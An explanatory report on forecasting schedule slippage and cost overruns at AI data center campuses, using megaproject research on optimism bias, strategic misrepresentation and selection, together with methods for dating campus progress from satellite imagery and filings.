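# Predicting delays and cost overruns in AI data center campuses from the record of megaprojects

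## What megaprojects and AI campuses are

A megaproject is a construction or engineering project that costs about a billion dollars or more. Familiar examples include dams, nuclear plants, high-speed railways and Olympic Games. An AI campus is a recent kind of megaproject, a single site with one or more data center buildings, and sometimes its own power plant, that a company builds mainly to hold AI chips. The largest campuses now under construction will each draw a gigawatt or more of electricity and cost tens of billions of dollars. Researchers have spent decades recording how far other large projects missed their opening dates, and a forecaster can use that record to decide how much to trust the dates builders announce for AI campuses.

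The billion-dollar threshold for megaprojects is a convention, and Bent Flyvbjerg, the Oxford professor whose data much of this field relies on, uses it loosely. His *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) adds that such projects typically take many years and involve many public and private parties. *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) adds a high level of innovation and complexity, and treats the dollar threshold as flexible. A gigawatt campus costs about thirty times the threshold, but it fits the definition less well on duration because builders plan to finish in about two years.

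### Overrun and slippage

Cost overrun is actual cost minus budgeted cost, divided by budgeted cost. *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) gives the usual version, which measures both costs in constant prices so that inflation does not count as overrun. If a developer budgets $12 billion for construction and spends $15 billion, the overrun is (15 − 12) ÷ 12 = 25%.

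Schedule slippage is calculated the same way. If the plan allowed 24 months and the work took 30, slippage is (30 − 24) ÷ 24 = 25%, or six months. Some researchers instead report the ratio of actual to planned time, as *Does Infrastructure Investment Lead to Economic Growth or Economic Fragility?* (2016) does for Chinese projects. A ratio of 1.25 is the same result as a slippage of 25%. Flyvbjerg cites preliminary Oxford figures showing an average delay of 45% for dams, which would turn ten planned years into fourteen and a half.

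Both measures need a baseline, the dated budget and schedule that the outcome is compared with. Researchers normally use the one in force at the decision to build. *Megaprojects and Risk* (2013) recounts how the managers of two Scandinavian sea crossings, the Great Belt and Øresund links, asked for a later baseline, set after politicians had approved costly design changes. The researchers refused because a decision should be judged by the information people had when they made it.

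### The record of large projects

Flyvbjerg's database holds more than 16,000 projects. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, they come from over 20 fields and 136 countries and go back to 1910. In an interview with Thought Economics, Flyvbjerg said that 91.5% go over budget, over schedule or both, and that only 0.5% meet both targets and deliver the benefits their promoters promised.

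In July 2026, when the dataset had grown to 22,000 projects, Alexander Budzier, who has co-written work with Flyvbjerg at Oxford, reported how often projects meet their budgets and schedules. Half of all projects come in on budget or better, but only 8% are on budget and on time (Project Management Institute, *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure*, 2026). So 42% keep to their budget but finish late, and they make up much of the 92% that go over budget, over schedule or both.

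Cost overruns are rarer but can be enormous. strategy+business reports a mean overrun of 62% across the 16,000 projects. If half of the projects have no overrun, the other half must average at least 124%, assuming the two versions of the dataset are similar. Statisticians call this a fat tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to dominate the average.

In *The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (2021), Flyvbjerg and Bester describe how researchers collected data on 2,062 public projects. The researchers took estimates and final costs from annual accounts, procurement records, auditors' data, questionnaires and interviews, and added other researchers' data after checking each entry. They kept only figures backed by documents and discarded about a quarter of the cost data, often because it was unclear which baseline or which year's prices a figure referred to. For *Double Whammy* (2013), a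 study of IT projects, researchers used US federal budget data and also asked organisations for their last 20 to 30 finished projects, which left the organisations less room to choose only their best projects. The median project in that study had a planned budget of $3.3 million, so not all the projects in this literature are megaprojects.

Flyvbjerg and Bester think their sample probably understates the problem, because organisations that keep good records tend to manage well and the owners of badly run projects often release nothing. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2013) makes a similar argument about an earlier set of transport projects. A bigger worry for AI campuses is that all 2,062 projects are public, the newest date from 2013, and none of the eight types is a data center. Flyvbjerg reports that private projects overrun too, but campuses differ from projects such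 as dams in ways other than ownership.

### An AI campus from the ground up

Stargate Abilene, a campus in Texas for the AI company OpenAI, is a good example. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks such sites through satellite images and permits, put the total cost at $32 billion. The institute's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes an 875-acre site where about 3,000 people were working in July 2025.

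Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish data centers from warehouses when seen from above: cooling units around the walls or on the roof, a row of backup generators (usually diesel), and a substation, where high-voltage power enters the site. That power can come from the grid or from power plants on the campus (on-site generation). Abilene's builders chose to start with their own gas turbines and connect to the grid later. Some developers provide only a powered shell (a finished outer building with a power supply) and leave the tenant to install the cooling, the electrical equipment inside and the chips.

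The chips sit in racks, cabinets a little over two meters tall. A standard rack from the chipmaker Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI calculation. It takes up less than a square meter of floor and costs about $3 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026). It uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid passes its heat to water, and chillers outside release it into the air.

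A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the average electricity use of Seattle. A campus's size in gigawatts can refer to facility power (everything the site can use) or IT power (the part available to computing equipment). Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power for hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers, and 1.4 times for everyone else. A "gigawatt campus" may therefore have only about 0.83 gigawatts for computing if a hyperscaler runs it, or 0.71 if another company does.

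Cost estimates vary as well. Epoch AI uses $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power: $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. *Not Your Grandfather's Data Center* (Bermudez, 2026) reports higher figures from a lecture by Catherine Hunt Ryan of the engineering firm Bechtel, who put construction at about $15 billion per gigawatt and chips at about $35 billion, plus more than $2 billion for a dedicated power plant. The totals differ by about a third, but computing hardware makes up about 70% of both. Rack prices give a similar hardware cost, since a gigawatt powers somewhat fewer than 10,000 racks, which at $3 million each come to a little under $30 billion. Owners will buy that hardware repeatedly, because Hunt Ryan expects a site and its shell to last thirty or forty years and the equipment inside only four to six.

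### Who builds it, and in what order

At Abilene, OpenAI is the AI company that wants the computing power, Oracle is the cloud provider that rents it out, and Crusoe is the developer that builds the campus. Elsewhere, one firm may fill several of these roles. Hyperscalers build many sites for themselves, while third-party developers build others for tenants. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis makes this distinction when it counts capacity under construction. Lenders provide money that the owner may take many years to repay.

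The utility that supplies the grid connection may have to invest before the data center exists. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that several developers may request connections for competing sites to serve the same expected demand. Building too little delays real projects, while building too much may leave the utility's other customers paying for lines that nobody uses.

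A project usually becomes public with an announcement, which commits the developer to very little. Announced capacity is the amount of power given in such announcements, whether or not construction has begun. Plans can shrink even after work begins. For example, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes that OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene.

The developer must also secure land, water and electricity, which can be quick or extremely slow. *From Grid to Chip* (2026) gives ten-year lead times from planning to grid connection in Amsterdam and Tokyo. S&P Global says permits typically take one to two years.

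Estimates of construction time vary widely. S&P Global gives 12 to 14 months, Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) gives 12 to 18, and *The Great AI Infrastructure Buildout* (Ansar, Lezak and Wolf, 2026) gives 18 to 24. For the very large sites that Epoch AI follows, GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the time from the start of construction to operation ranges from just over a year to about 3.6 years. Some of the spread probably comes from mixing ordinary data centers with giant ones, and some from different definitions of a finished site.

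Once the roof is on, crews fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. Engineers then test power, cooling and controls in stages, a process called commissioning. Epoch AI assumes by default that 150 days pass between a finished roof and first operation, or longer if cooling or power equipment has not arrived. Most of the campus may still be unfinished when the first part starts operating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* forecast that the last phase of Microsoft's Fairwater site would start operating eighteen months after the first. Companies do not always disclose these phases when they announce a total for the campus.

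### The inside view and the outside view

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman led a team in Israel writing a school textbook on judgment and decision making. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, he recalls asking everyone to write down how much longer they would need to finish a draft. Their answers clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from the same point. The expert realised that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished eight years later.

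The team reached its two-year estimate by taking the inside view, which means extrapolating from its own plan and its progress so far. The outside view starts from what happened to similar projects. Its forecast was almost exactly right in this case, but Kahneman calls that a fluke. A better reason to use it is that no plan lists the illnesses, divorces and bureaucratic problems that will delay the work, while the completion times of earlier teams already reflect them.

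The inside view of an AI campus is the builder's schedule, with dates for the permit, the transformers and the last rack. A forecaster who takes the outside view looks at how finished projects of the same kind did against their schedules. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, argues that the outside view is usually more accurate, especially when an organisation is building something for the first time. He concedes that it cannot predict outcomes more extreme than any precedent, and that comparable projects are harder to find when the technology is new. The shortage of comparable projects is a serious problem for AI campuses, because hardly anyone had finished a gigawatt campus before 2026.

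### Which kind of project is it?

In Construction Briefing's *Megaprojects*, Flyvbjerg contrasts nuclear plants, which are mostly bespoke and built on site, with wind and solar farms, where crews repeat the same unit and get better at it. An AI campus has elements of both. Its rows of identical racks resemble a solar farm, and its halls resemble warehouses. But its power supply can be a large engineering project in its own right, and getting a hundred thousand chips to work as one machine has something in common with IT projects, which have had some of the worst overruns on record.

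Early cases are mixed. Epoch AI notes that the AI company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after being told the job would take two years. Yet Ansar and colleagues describe finished data halls that stood idle for months because substation transformers were late. The answer may also differ between schedule and cost. A campus can't open until its slowest chain of tasks, called the critical path, is complete, so one nuclear-like component could delay a site that is otherwise as simple as a warehouse. Total cost is the sum across all components, and most of it is chips.

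The choice makes a large difference to how fast AI companies gain computing power. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a campus with a 24-month plan slips by 45%, as dams do, it opens about eleven months late, and on that trend the record nearly triples during the delay. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) values the lost time at the rental price of the idle computing, $2.40 an hour for each H100, an older Nvidia chip, which comes to almost $6 million a day for 100,000 of them. In Bermudez, Hunt Ryan estimates the lost revenue for a full gigawatt at $29 million a day. If every campus slipped by the same proportion, no company would fall behind its rivals, but the seven-month doubling time would get longer.

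## Why large projects overrun, and whether AI builders share the causes

Dams and railways can help forecasters predict delays at AI campuses only if the same causes affect both. Managers usually attribute an overrun to an event, such as unexpectedly hard rock, a rise in steel prices, or a design change by the client. The *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), on a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, treats such explanations as incomplete. Builders know that ground conditions and prices vary, and they could have allowed for it. An overrun therefore means that somebody underestimated a risk, through bad luck or error, through optimism, or on purpose.

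### Optimism and deception

Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, defines optimism bias as the tendency to be too hopeful about the outcome of planned actions. This bias leads planners to underestimate cost, time and risk and to overestimate benefits, an error called the planning fallacy. Planners who make this error believe their own figures.

A planner can review every task in a schedule, find each one likely to finish on time, and still promise a date that the project will probably miss. For example, if a schedule has 20 tasks, each with an independent 95% chance of finishing on time, the chance that all 20 do is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

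In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl doubted that optimism could explain most overruns. They found it a credible explanation when people were estimating costs for the first or second time, but expected professionals to learn from experience. Kahneman and Dan Lovallo disputed this in *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, saying that one can't assume experts learn from their own mistakes or anyone else's. Their objection is reasonable, at least for megaprojects, because an engineer who works on ten-year projects will see only three or four of them finish.

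Flyvbjerg's own explanation was strategic misrepresentation, which means deliberately distorting figures to get a project approved. Sponsors compete for limited funds, and a low estimate improves their chances. Construction is well under way by the time the real cost comes out, and owners rarely abandon a half-built project because of an overrun. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) links this to a principal-agent problem, in which the person preparing the estimate has different interests from the person who pays.

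Some of the evidence that cost estimates are deliberately set too low comes from people who admitted doing it. A transport consultant told Flyvbjerg about asking an engineer why cost estimates were always too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". Martin Wachs, a planning professor in California, interviewed a planner who had repeatedly raised passenger forecasts and cut cost estimates for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the line cost more and carried fewer people than forecast, the politician blamed the planner's office.

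Kahneman and Flyvbjerg eventually agreed that optimism and deception both explain overruns. Optimism is present almost everywhere, and deception matters more as the stakes and political pressure rise. Flyvbjerg considers these highest when a minister or chief executive must have a particular project.

Past railway overruns reflect both optimism and deception, so someone using them to forecast a new railway doesn't need to separate the two. The distinction matters when a forecaster uses one industry's record to predict overruns in another, because optimism should occur wherever people make plans, while deception depends on who has to approve the project and what they want to hear.

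### Selection

*Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) points out that overruns can also occur when every estimate is honest and the estimates are right on average. A company might have three possible sites for a plant that would cost $10 billion at any of them. Its engineers don't know the true cost, and their estimates are $8 billion, $10 billion and $12 billion, which average $10 billion. The company picks the site with the $8 billion estimate, spends $10 billion and has an overrun of 25%. Economists call this the winner's curse. Nobody discovers that the $12 billion estimate was too high, because nobody builds there.

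The effect depends on how many proposals are rejected. If the company builds on the two sites with the lowest estimates, it budgets $18 billion and spends $20 billion, an overrun of 11%. If it builds on all three, the overrun disappears. Eliasson and Fosgerau use a database of projects to show that the effect may be substantial. Dishonest estimates would add to it, since the sponsor who understates costs the most has the best chance of being selected.

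### Changes, surprises and long schedules

Most large projects change between the first idea and the finished structure. Owners become more ambitious, regulators ask for a different standard, or workers find something unexpected in the ground. The parts of a large project depend on one another, so one change can force several teams to redo their work. *Cost overruns in Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure Projects* (2013) classes poor design and incomplete estimates as technical explanations, separate from psychological and political ones. Flyvbjerg sees them as a result of bias. In his account, biased planners underestimate the scope, which then grows during construction and raises costs.

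The longer a project takes, the more likely it is to be hit by an outside shock. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year of a serious one, such as a recession or the bankruptcy of a key supplier. A two-year project has about a 10% chance of being hit, and a ten-year project has about a 40% chance. Delays also make further delays more likely, because they leave more time for such shocks. *The Particulars of Megaprojects* gives the example of two new reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia, which had a budget of $14 billion and were due to open in 2016 and 2017. They opened in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion. If they had been on time, they would have been running before the COVID-19 pandemic began.

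### The dispute with Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui

In *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) called the *Underestimating Costs* study's choice between error and lie a false dichotomy. They also objected that its baseline, the budget at the decision to build, could inflate overruns. They preferred the budget at the signing of the construction contract, which comes later and usually gives a smaller overrun. They attributed overruns mainly to changes of scope and the complexity of the work, and said no evidence supported the claims of delusion and deception.

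Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) answered point by point in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*. They said the contract budget is the right baseline for judging a contractor, and the earlier budget is the right one for judging the decision to build. They stood by their finding that 86% of transport projects go over budget, and cited Love's own study of 58 Australian projects, in which 55 had gone over budget even when measured from the contract.

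They argued that honest mistakes should produce about as many overestimates of cost as underestimates. They rejected that hypothesis (p < 0.001), meaning that if it were true, a result at least as lopsided as theirs would occur less than once in a thousand times. As evidence of deception, they cited Wachs's interviews and their own. One planner told them that planners often know the budget is too low but find it hard to tell politicians, because high costs reduce the chance of national funding.

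Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019) continued the criticism in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, blaming a "compulsion to theorize" for the habit of using the planning fallacy to explain almost everything about projects.

Flyvbjerg's side has the stronger argument about how common overruns are, since even Love's figures support it. Neither side is clearly right about which baseline to use, because they are measuring different things. But the critics' complaint matters for forecasting, because slippage measured from the decision to build probably overstates the delay to expect on a date that a contractor offers after signing, when the design is firmer.

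Flyvbjerg's account of the causes is less well supported. The statistical test shows that the errors on finished projects tend in one direction, but selection would also produce that pattern, as the three sites show. His claim that bias is the root cause also depends partly on how he defines bias. If planners should have foreseen every change of scope, then any change they missed counts as evidence of bias. The interviews are good evidence that some planners lied, but they don't establish how many did, and the quoted interviews come from transport projects that needed public money. A forecaster can rely on the size and direction of past overruns without accepting that deception caused most of them.

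### Hirschman's hiding hand

The economist Albert Hirschman thought that underestimating a project could be a good thing. In *Development Projects Observed* (1967), he argued that people take on hard projects because a "hiding hand" conceals obstacles that would have put them off, and that they then overcome those obstacles with ingenuity they didn't know they had. If he was right, a typical project that costs more than expected should also be more useful than expected. Hirschman based the idea on 11 projects, and one of his favorites, a paper mill in Pakistan, later failed.

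Flyvbjerg and Sunstein (2015), in *The Principle of the Malevolent Hiding Hand*, tested the idea on the 2,062 public projects described in the previous section. They had data on both costs and benefits for 327 of them, and measured benefits by use in the first year, such as the number of passengers on a railway. On average, these projects cost 1.53 times their estimates and delivered 0.89 times the forecast benefits. Hirschman's pattern, in which extra benefits outweigh extra costs, appeared in 22% of them. One was the Great Belt bridge in Denmark, which cost 45% more than planned and delivered 90% more benefits than forecast. First-year figures could understate the benefits of projects that start slowly, but Flyvbjerg and Sunstein report that projects with a poor first year tend to stay below forecast.

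Lavagnon Ika, one of Love's co-authors, got the opposite result after asking World Bank supervisors to rate projects from memory on a seven-point scale. In the 161 replies, the planning fallacy appeared in only 3% of projects, and Hirschman's pattern was four times as common. Flyvbjerg (2018), in *Planning Fallacy or Hiding Hand*, objected that people remember their own projects too favorably, and that Ika had counted four of the seven points as success. The scale can't explain much of the gap, because random answers would have counted as successes only 57% of the time, far too few to turn Flyvbjerg's 80% into 3%. The reliance on memory is a bigger weakness, and records of cost and use are better evidence. Hirschman seems to have described a real pattern, found in about a fifth of projects.

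AI companies may be betting that they belong to that fifth. If a gigawatt of computing earns $29 million a day, as Hunt Ryan estimates, an owner could go far over budget and still make a profit, though the high revenue would not make an overrun less likely.

### What AI builders share with earlier promoters

Railway promoters have to persuade governments, which worry about cost, while developers of AI campuses have to persuade tenants, lenders and investors, who want to know how large a campus will be and how soon it will open. Developers are therefore more likely to exaggerate how many gigawatts a campus will have and how soon it will open than to understate its budget. A company that builds with its own money gains little by underestimating its costs, and a large spending figure can even impress investors.

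An announcement made to attract customers or impress rivals is weak evidence about when a campus will open, even if the company isn't lying. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) give examples in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, written for SemiAnalysis. A company called Energy Abundance announced a five-gigawatt "Data City", with the first 300 megawatts to open in 2026, but they have found no news of it since and no sign of work in satellite images. In June 2025, APR Energy gave early 2026 as the date for the first phase of a 400-megawatt campus in Texas while it was still looking for a customer. Established companies also make ambitious claims. The Information reported that Larry Ellison of Oracle had said Abilene could grow to as many as 20 buildings, when the Texas grid operator could supply only eight until it had more capacity.

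Inexperience is easier to document. In March 2025 the developer DataOne, which had never built a data center in the United States, planned to deliver the first 50 megawatts of a New Jersey campus for the cloud company Nebius in four months. Late suppliers pushed that to six. The building went up quickly, but cooling and electrical work took much longer, and Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that all 50 megawatts were ready only in January or February 2026. That is ten or eleven months instead of four, a slippage of 150% to 175%. They still call this very fast by industry standards, which suggests that the schedule was more at fault than the work. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl thought optimism was a credible explanation for overruns in cases like this, where the planners are inexperienced.

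Competition for tenants also creates a winner's curse, because the developer that wins a tenant tends to be one that underestimated its schedule. Suppose three developers would each need 24 months but honestly estimate 20, 24 and 28. A tenant in a hurry signs with the one that offers 20 months and gets its building four months, or 20%, late. If computing were so scarce that tenants signed with all three, the average error would be zero. But tenants probably have a choice, at least on paper, because Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a large oversupply of early-stage projects. A hyperscaler building for itself is less exposed, although it still has to choose among sites.

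Scope can also change during a short build. The reasons for delay at Core Scientific's campus in Denton, Texas, which the company was preparing for the cloud provider CoreWeave, included permits, bad weather and a redesign of the infrastructure for Nvidia's GB200 system. The designers of an AI campus may have to change the cooling and power systems because the chips have changed, whereas a dam's designers can assume that water will behave the same way when they finish.

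### What might protect AI campuses

AI companies mostly risk private money, which should make them more careful. Flyvbjerg told Jakobsen and Mortensen in September 2026 (*For lidt ”skin in the game” i offentlige megaprojekter*) that public decision makers have less of their own at stake than private ones and rarely have to answer for a failed project. He thinks poor preparation is somewhat more common in the public sector, but he sees it in both sectors.

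Commercial discipline did not prevent overruns in the oil and gas industry, where companies spend enormous sums on projects and lose money when they get them wrong. *The Particulars of Megaprojects* describes a 2014 review by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of oil and gas projects costing over a billion dollars. Of the 205 with cost data, 64% went over budget, and the average final cost was 59% above the first estimate. Of the 242 with schedule data, 73% were late.

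In a 2011 paper, the consultant Edward Merrow compared the schedules of oil and gas production megaprojects with benchmarks from similar projects and found that owners had allowed only about 90% of the normal time on average. A project with that schedule will take 11% longer than planned even if work goes at a normal pace (1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.11). Merrow blamed the rush to start selling oil, which he thought was adding tens of billions of dollars a year to costs and reducing production after start-up. An AI company that loses millions of dollars for each day of delay has the same reason to approve a schedule that is too short.

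Late delivery also costs developers money. In Fierce Network's *Optimism could kill the data center boom*, Atif Ansar, who co-signed Flyvbjerg's reply to Love, says that tenants can leave or charge penalties, and that a three-month delay can wipe out a data center's net present value (the value today of all its future profits). These penalties give a developer a strong reason to finish quickly once it has signed, but less reason to be honest about the schedule beforehand, because a developer that names a later date may never get the contract. By Ansar's count, nine in ten data centers are late, by an average of 34%, which would add about eight months to a two-year project. The exact figure needs some caution, because Ansar founded the scheduling-software company Foresight Works and his data come partly from private equity firms that finance data centers. But it does suggest that penalties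 have not stopped delays from being common.

The short construction period is a more convincing difference. A campus that takes two years to build is much less likely to run into a recession or a change of government than a dam that takes ten. But the period of risk may start well before construction, since Knuhtsen and colleagues say more than four years can pass between buying the land and delivering the data center. A short schedule also makes each delay proportionally larger. A three-month wait for a transformer is 12.5% of a two-year schedule but only 2.5% of a ten-year one.

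Experience is the last factor that might protect AI builders from overruns. Hyperscalers build data centers repeatedly, so they can compare a new schedule with their own finished projects. Executives and investors told The Information that they expected delays to separate the best operators from the rest in 2026. Over six months, SemiAnalysis changed its forecast of what North American hyperscalers would build for themselves by the end of 2026 by only about 1%, and its forecast of capacity that developers rent to others by less than 5%. These small changes are encouraging, though SemiAnalysis sells the forecasts. They also show only that hyperscalers are building about as fast as SemiAnalysis expected, and it may have expected later dates than the hyperscalers' own plans did.

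SynMax, a company that monitors construction sites, gives a reason for doubt. Among 138 data centers due to open in 2025, Meta had the fastest single build, but its 11 projects overall took longer than the industry average. SynMax concluded that the construction method mattered more than the owner. Its figures measure building time, so a slow builder could still have kept to a realistic schedule. Experience may also be harder to use when a company is expanding this fast. *The Particulars of Megaprojects* reports a survey of 76 large industrial projects in which unplanned changes in key personnel and optimism bias each affected 59% of projects. Companies starting many campuses at once will have to divide their experienced managers among more projects.

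The table compares the strength of each cause at AI campuses with its strength in publicly funded megaprojects.

| Cause | Mechanism | At AI campuses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism bias and the planning fallacy | Planners expect each task to go well and underestimate the chance that something will go wrong | Unchanged for experienced owners, stronger for new developers |
| Strategic misrepresentation | Promoters shade their figures to win approval, money or customers | Stronger for dates and capacity, weaker for costs |
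| Selection | Proposals with the most underestimated cost or time are the likeliest to win | Stronger where tenants choose developers by delivery date, weaker where owners build for themselves |
| Scope change and technical surprise | A change to one part forces teams to redo others | Roughly unchanged, because new chips can force a redesign of otherwise familiar buildings |
| Long duration | More years of work bring more outside shocks | Weaker, although each month lost is a larger share of a short schedule |

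## Deciding what counts as late, and how to see it from outside

Before calling a campus late, a forecaster has to choose a baseline, a definition of completion and a unit of power. Judging lateness is fairly easy for a bridge, which opens to traffic once, but a campus opens in pieces over several years, and the builder, the tenant and the utility may each date its opening differently. One site in New Jersey was on time, six months late or almost a year late, depending on these choices.

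### Which promise to hold the builder to

Percentage slippage is the delay divided by the planned duration, so it depends on which start date is used. Suppose a builder promises to finish a campus in July 2027 and finishes in January 2028, six months late. Measured from groundbreaking in January 2026, the planned duration was 18 months and slippage is 33%. Measured from an announcement in July 2025, the planned duration was 24 months and slippage is 25%. The delay in months is the same either way, so it is the safer figure to report first.

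The announced date is the easiest baseline to find, and it is useful for judging how far to trust press releases. But developers often announce a date before they have permits or a customer, so missing it is weak evidence of how well they build. In February 2025 the developer Cloudburst said the first 50 MW of a Texas campus would open in the third quarter of 2026, although it still lacked many approvals. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that it broke ground that November, later moved the date back by a quarter, and had not started on the building's shell by June 2026.

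Permits are useful because a public authority dates them. But a campus needs several, and developers don't always wait for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes an aerial photograph from spring 2025 showing 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the authorities had offered permits for 15.

Groundbreaking is visible from space and costs substantial money, so it is a better sign that a project will happen. SynMax's *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures* (2026) reports that the company had seen land clearing at projects totalling 136 GW, and that owners had cancelled only one of them, a 150 MW solar farm. Some of the others may still fail. The main difficulty is deciding which day counts as groundbreaking, since one tracker may include work that another classes as site preparation.

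A signed lease or loan is the closest equivalent to the decision to build, the baseline that researchers and their critics have argued over for other megaprojects. By then the developer has had to name dates and usually faces penalties for missing them. For example, Nebius' *Form 6-K* (2025), a US securities filing, describes a contract to supply Microsoft from the New Jersey site. Nebius must pay damages for late delivery, and Microsoft can cancel an overdue part of the order after a grace period if Nebius can't offer other capacity. However, the delivery dates in such contracts are often secret, and measuring from a contract signed halfway through construction misses any earlier delay.

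The best default baseline for measuring delay is the schedule in force when construction starts, with time counted from that day. The builder has committed serious money by then, and outsiders can roughly check the start date. An earlier announcement that gave a different schedule is worth recording separately, because the difference shows how much to discount the next announcement. If the tenant signs a lease before work begins and its dates are public, those dates are a good alternative baseline.

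Later changes to a schedule can be hard to interpret when the new date is for a different event. Core Scientific first planned to begin delivering capacity to CoreWeave by the middle of 2025, then told investors it would deliver 250 MW by the end of that year. The six months between those dates don't measure a delay, because the first date was for beginning delivery and the second was for delivering 250 MW.

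### Which finishing line, and in which megawatts

A developer's work may end when the building is handed over, so handover is the right date for judging whether the developer was late. But it is a poor guide to when anyone can use the computers. The construction law firm Fenwick Elliott, in *Delay Claims in Data Centre Construction*, points out that late permanent power, cooling water or network connections commonly hold up commissioning, and that when halls share cables, engineers can be unable to switch on one hall until they have finished pulling cable for another.

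The date of first power matters to a utility planning its supply, but a site may initially draw only a small fraction of its total power. The date when chips are in use is closer to what customers pay for, but harder to observe. Epoch AI notes that some companies call a site "operational" when it starts drawing power, and others when the first clusters of chips come online.

For the largest sites, one gigawatt is a convenient threshold because it is the same everywhere, but a campus can pass it with most of its buildings unfinished. Completing the whole campus is the strictest test of an announcement, though owners revise their plans and may never build the last building.

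A sensible default is to count a project as delivered once chips are in use across the capacity the builder promised. If the builder promised 50 MW by July, the project is on time if chips are in use across 50 MW by then, whatever size the campus later reaches. When outsiders can't tell whether the chips are running, the best substitute is a complete cooling system and a working power supply. The resulting date will tend to be too early, because chips can't run at full load until both are in place.

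Whether a campus is late can also depend on whether its capacity is measured as facility power or IT power. At Abilene in March 2026, Epoch AI recorded 288 MW of facility power and 206 MW of IT power, a ratio of 1.4. If a campus with that ratio adds 100 MW of facility power a month, it will reach one gigawatt of IT power four months after it reaches one gigawatt of facility power, because one gigawatt of IT power requires 1.4 gigawatts of facility power.

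Reports often don't say what their megawatt figures measure. For the New Jersey site, *Nebius Vineland*, a profile by the energy analytics firm Cleanview, gives 300 MW for the planned IT capacity and 328 MW for the fuel cells meant to supply it. *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026) gives 350 MW for the most the site is designed to draw. A forecaster should use the measure the developer used in its promise. If the developer didn't specify one, facility power is the fairer assumption because it is the easier target to meet. IT power is better for adding up computing capacity.

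### How outsiders date progress

Epoch AI's public records of the largest US sites use three milestones. Construction kickoff is the start of land clearing or building work, which analysts confirm from satellite images or local permits. A site is first operational when there is evidence of a live electrical load, or of a finished building with cooling and power equipment. The 1 GW milestone is the date facility power first reaches a gigawatt. Updates are irregular, so a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 GW when Epoch AI first records it as having passed 1 GW.

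Satellite images can show a finished roof but not the work underneath it, so Epoch AI by default assumes 150 days for fitting-out when it estimates operational dates. This is reasonable for a single site, but any calculation of how long fitting-out takes that uses these dates will partly reflect that assumption.

Capacity is easier to estimate than one might expect, because almost all the electricity a data center uses turns into heat, and the equipment that removes it usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI identifies the type of equipment, counts the units and their fans, and estimates the capacity of each unit from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then makes two calculations:

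IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the ratio of facility power to IT power, normally 1.2 or 1.4 in Epoch AI's estimates. At a Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow listed in the building's permit converts to about 212 MW.

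Most estimates won't be that close. Depending on how the operator runs the equipment, the true cooling capacity could be twice the estimate or half of it. Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. Where it had another figure to compare with, such as a chip count, its estimates were 77% to 118% of that figure, and it expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4. It tuned the model on the same comparisons, though, so errors at new sites may be somewhat larger. Misidentifying the equipment causes larger errors. Analysts once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was impossible for a building of that size. And the standard Amazon data center has no obvious fans outside to count.

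An error in estimating a campus's power leads to an error in estimating when it reached a given capacity. Suppose analysts believe that a campus adding 100 MW a month has just reached one gigawatt. If they are wrong by a factor of 1.4, it may have only 710 MW and need three more months, or it may have 1.4 GW and have passed one gigawatt four months ago. If it has only half the power they estimated, it needs five more months. A delay of two or three months, estimated from cooling equipment alone, could easily be measurement error.

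Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI found six sources for the facility power of each Abilene building, with figures from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. Air quality permits usually list the backup generators and their capacity, which often matches the site's peak demand but can be much lower at the largest sites. Companies word their filings more carefully than their press releases because misleading investors has legal consequences, but they still decide what "delivered" means.

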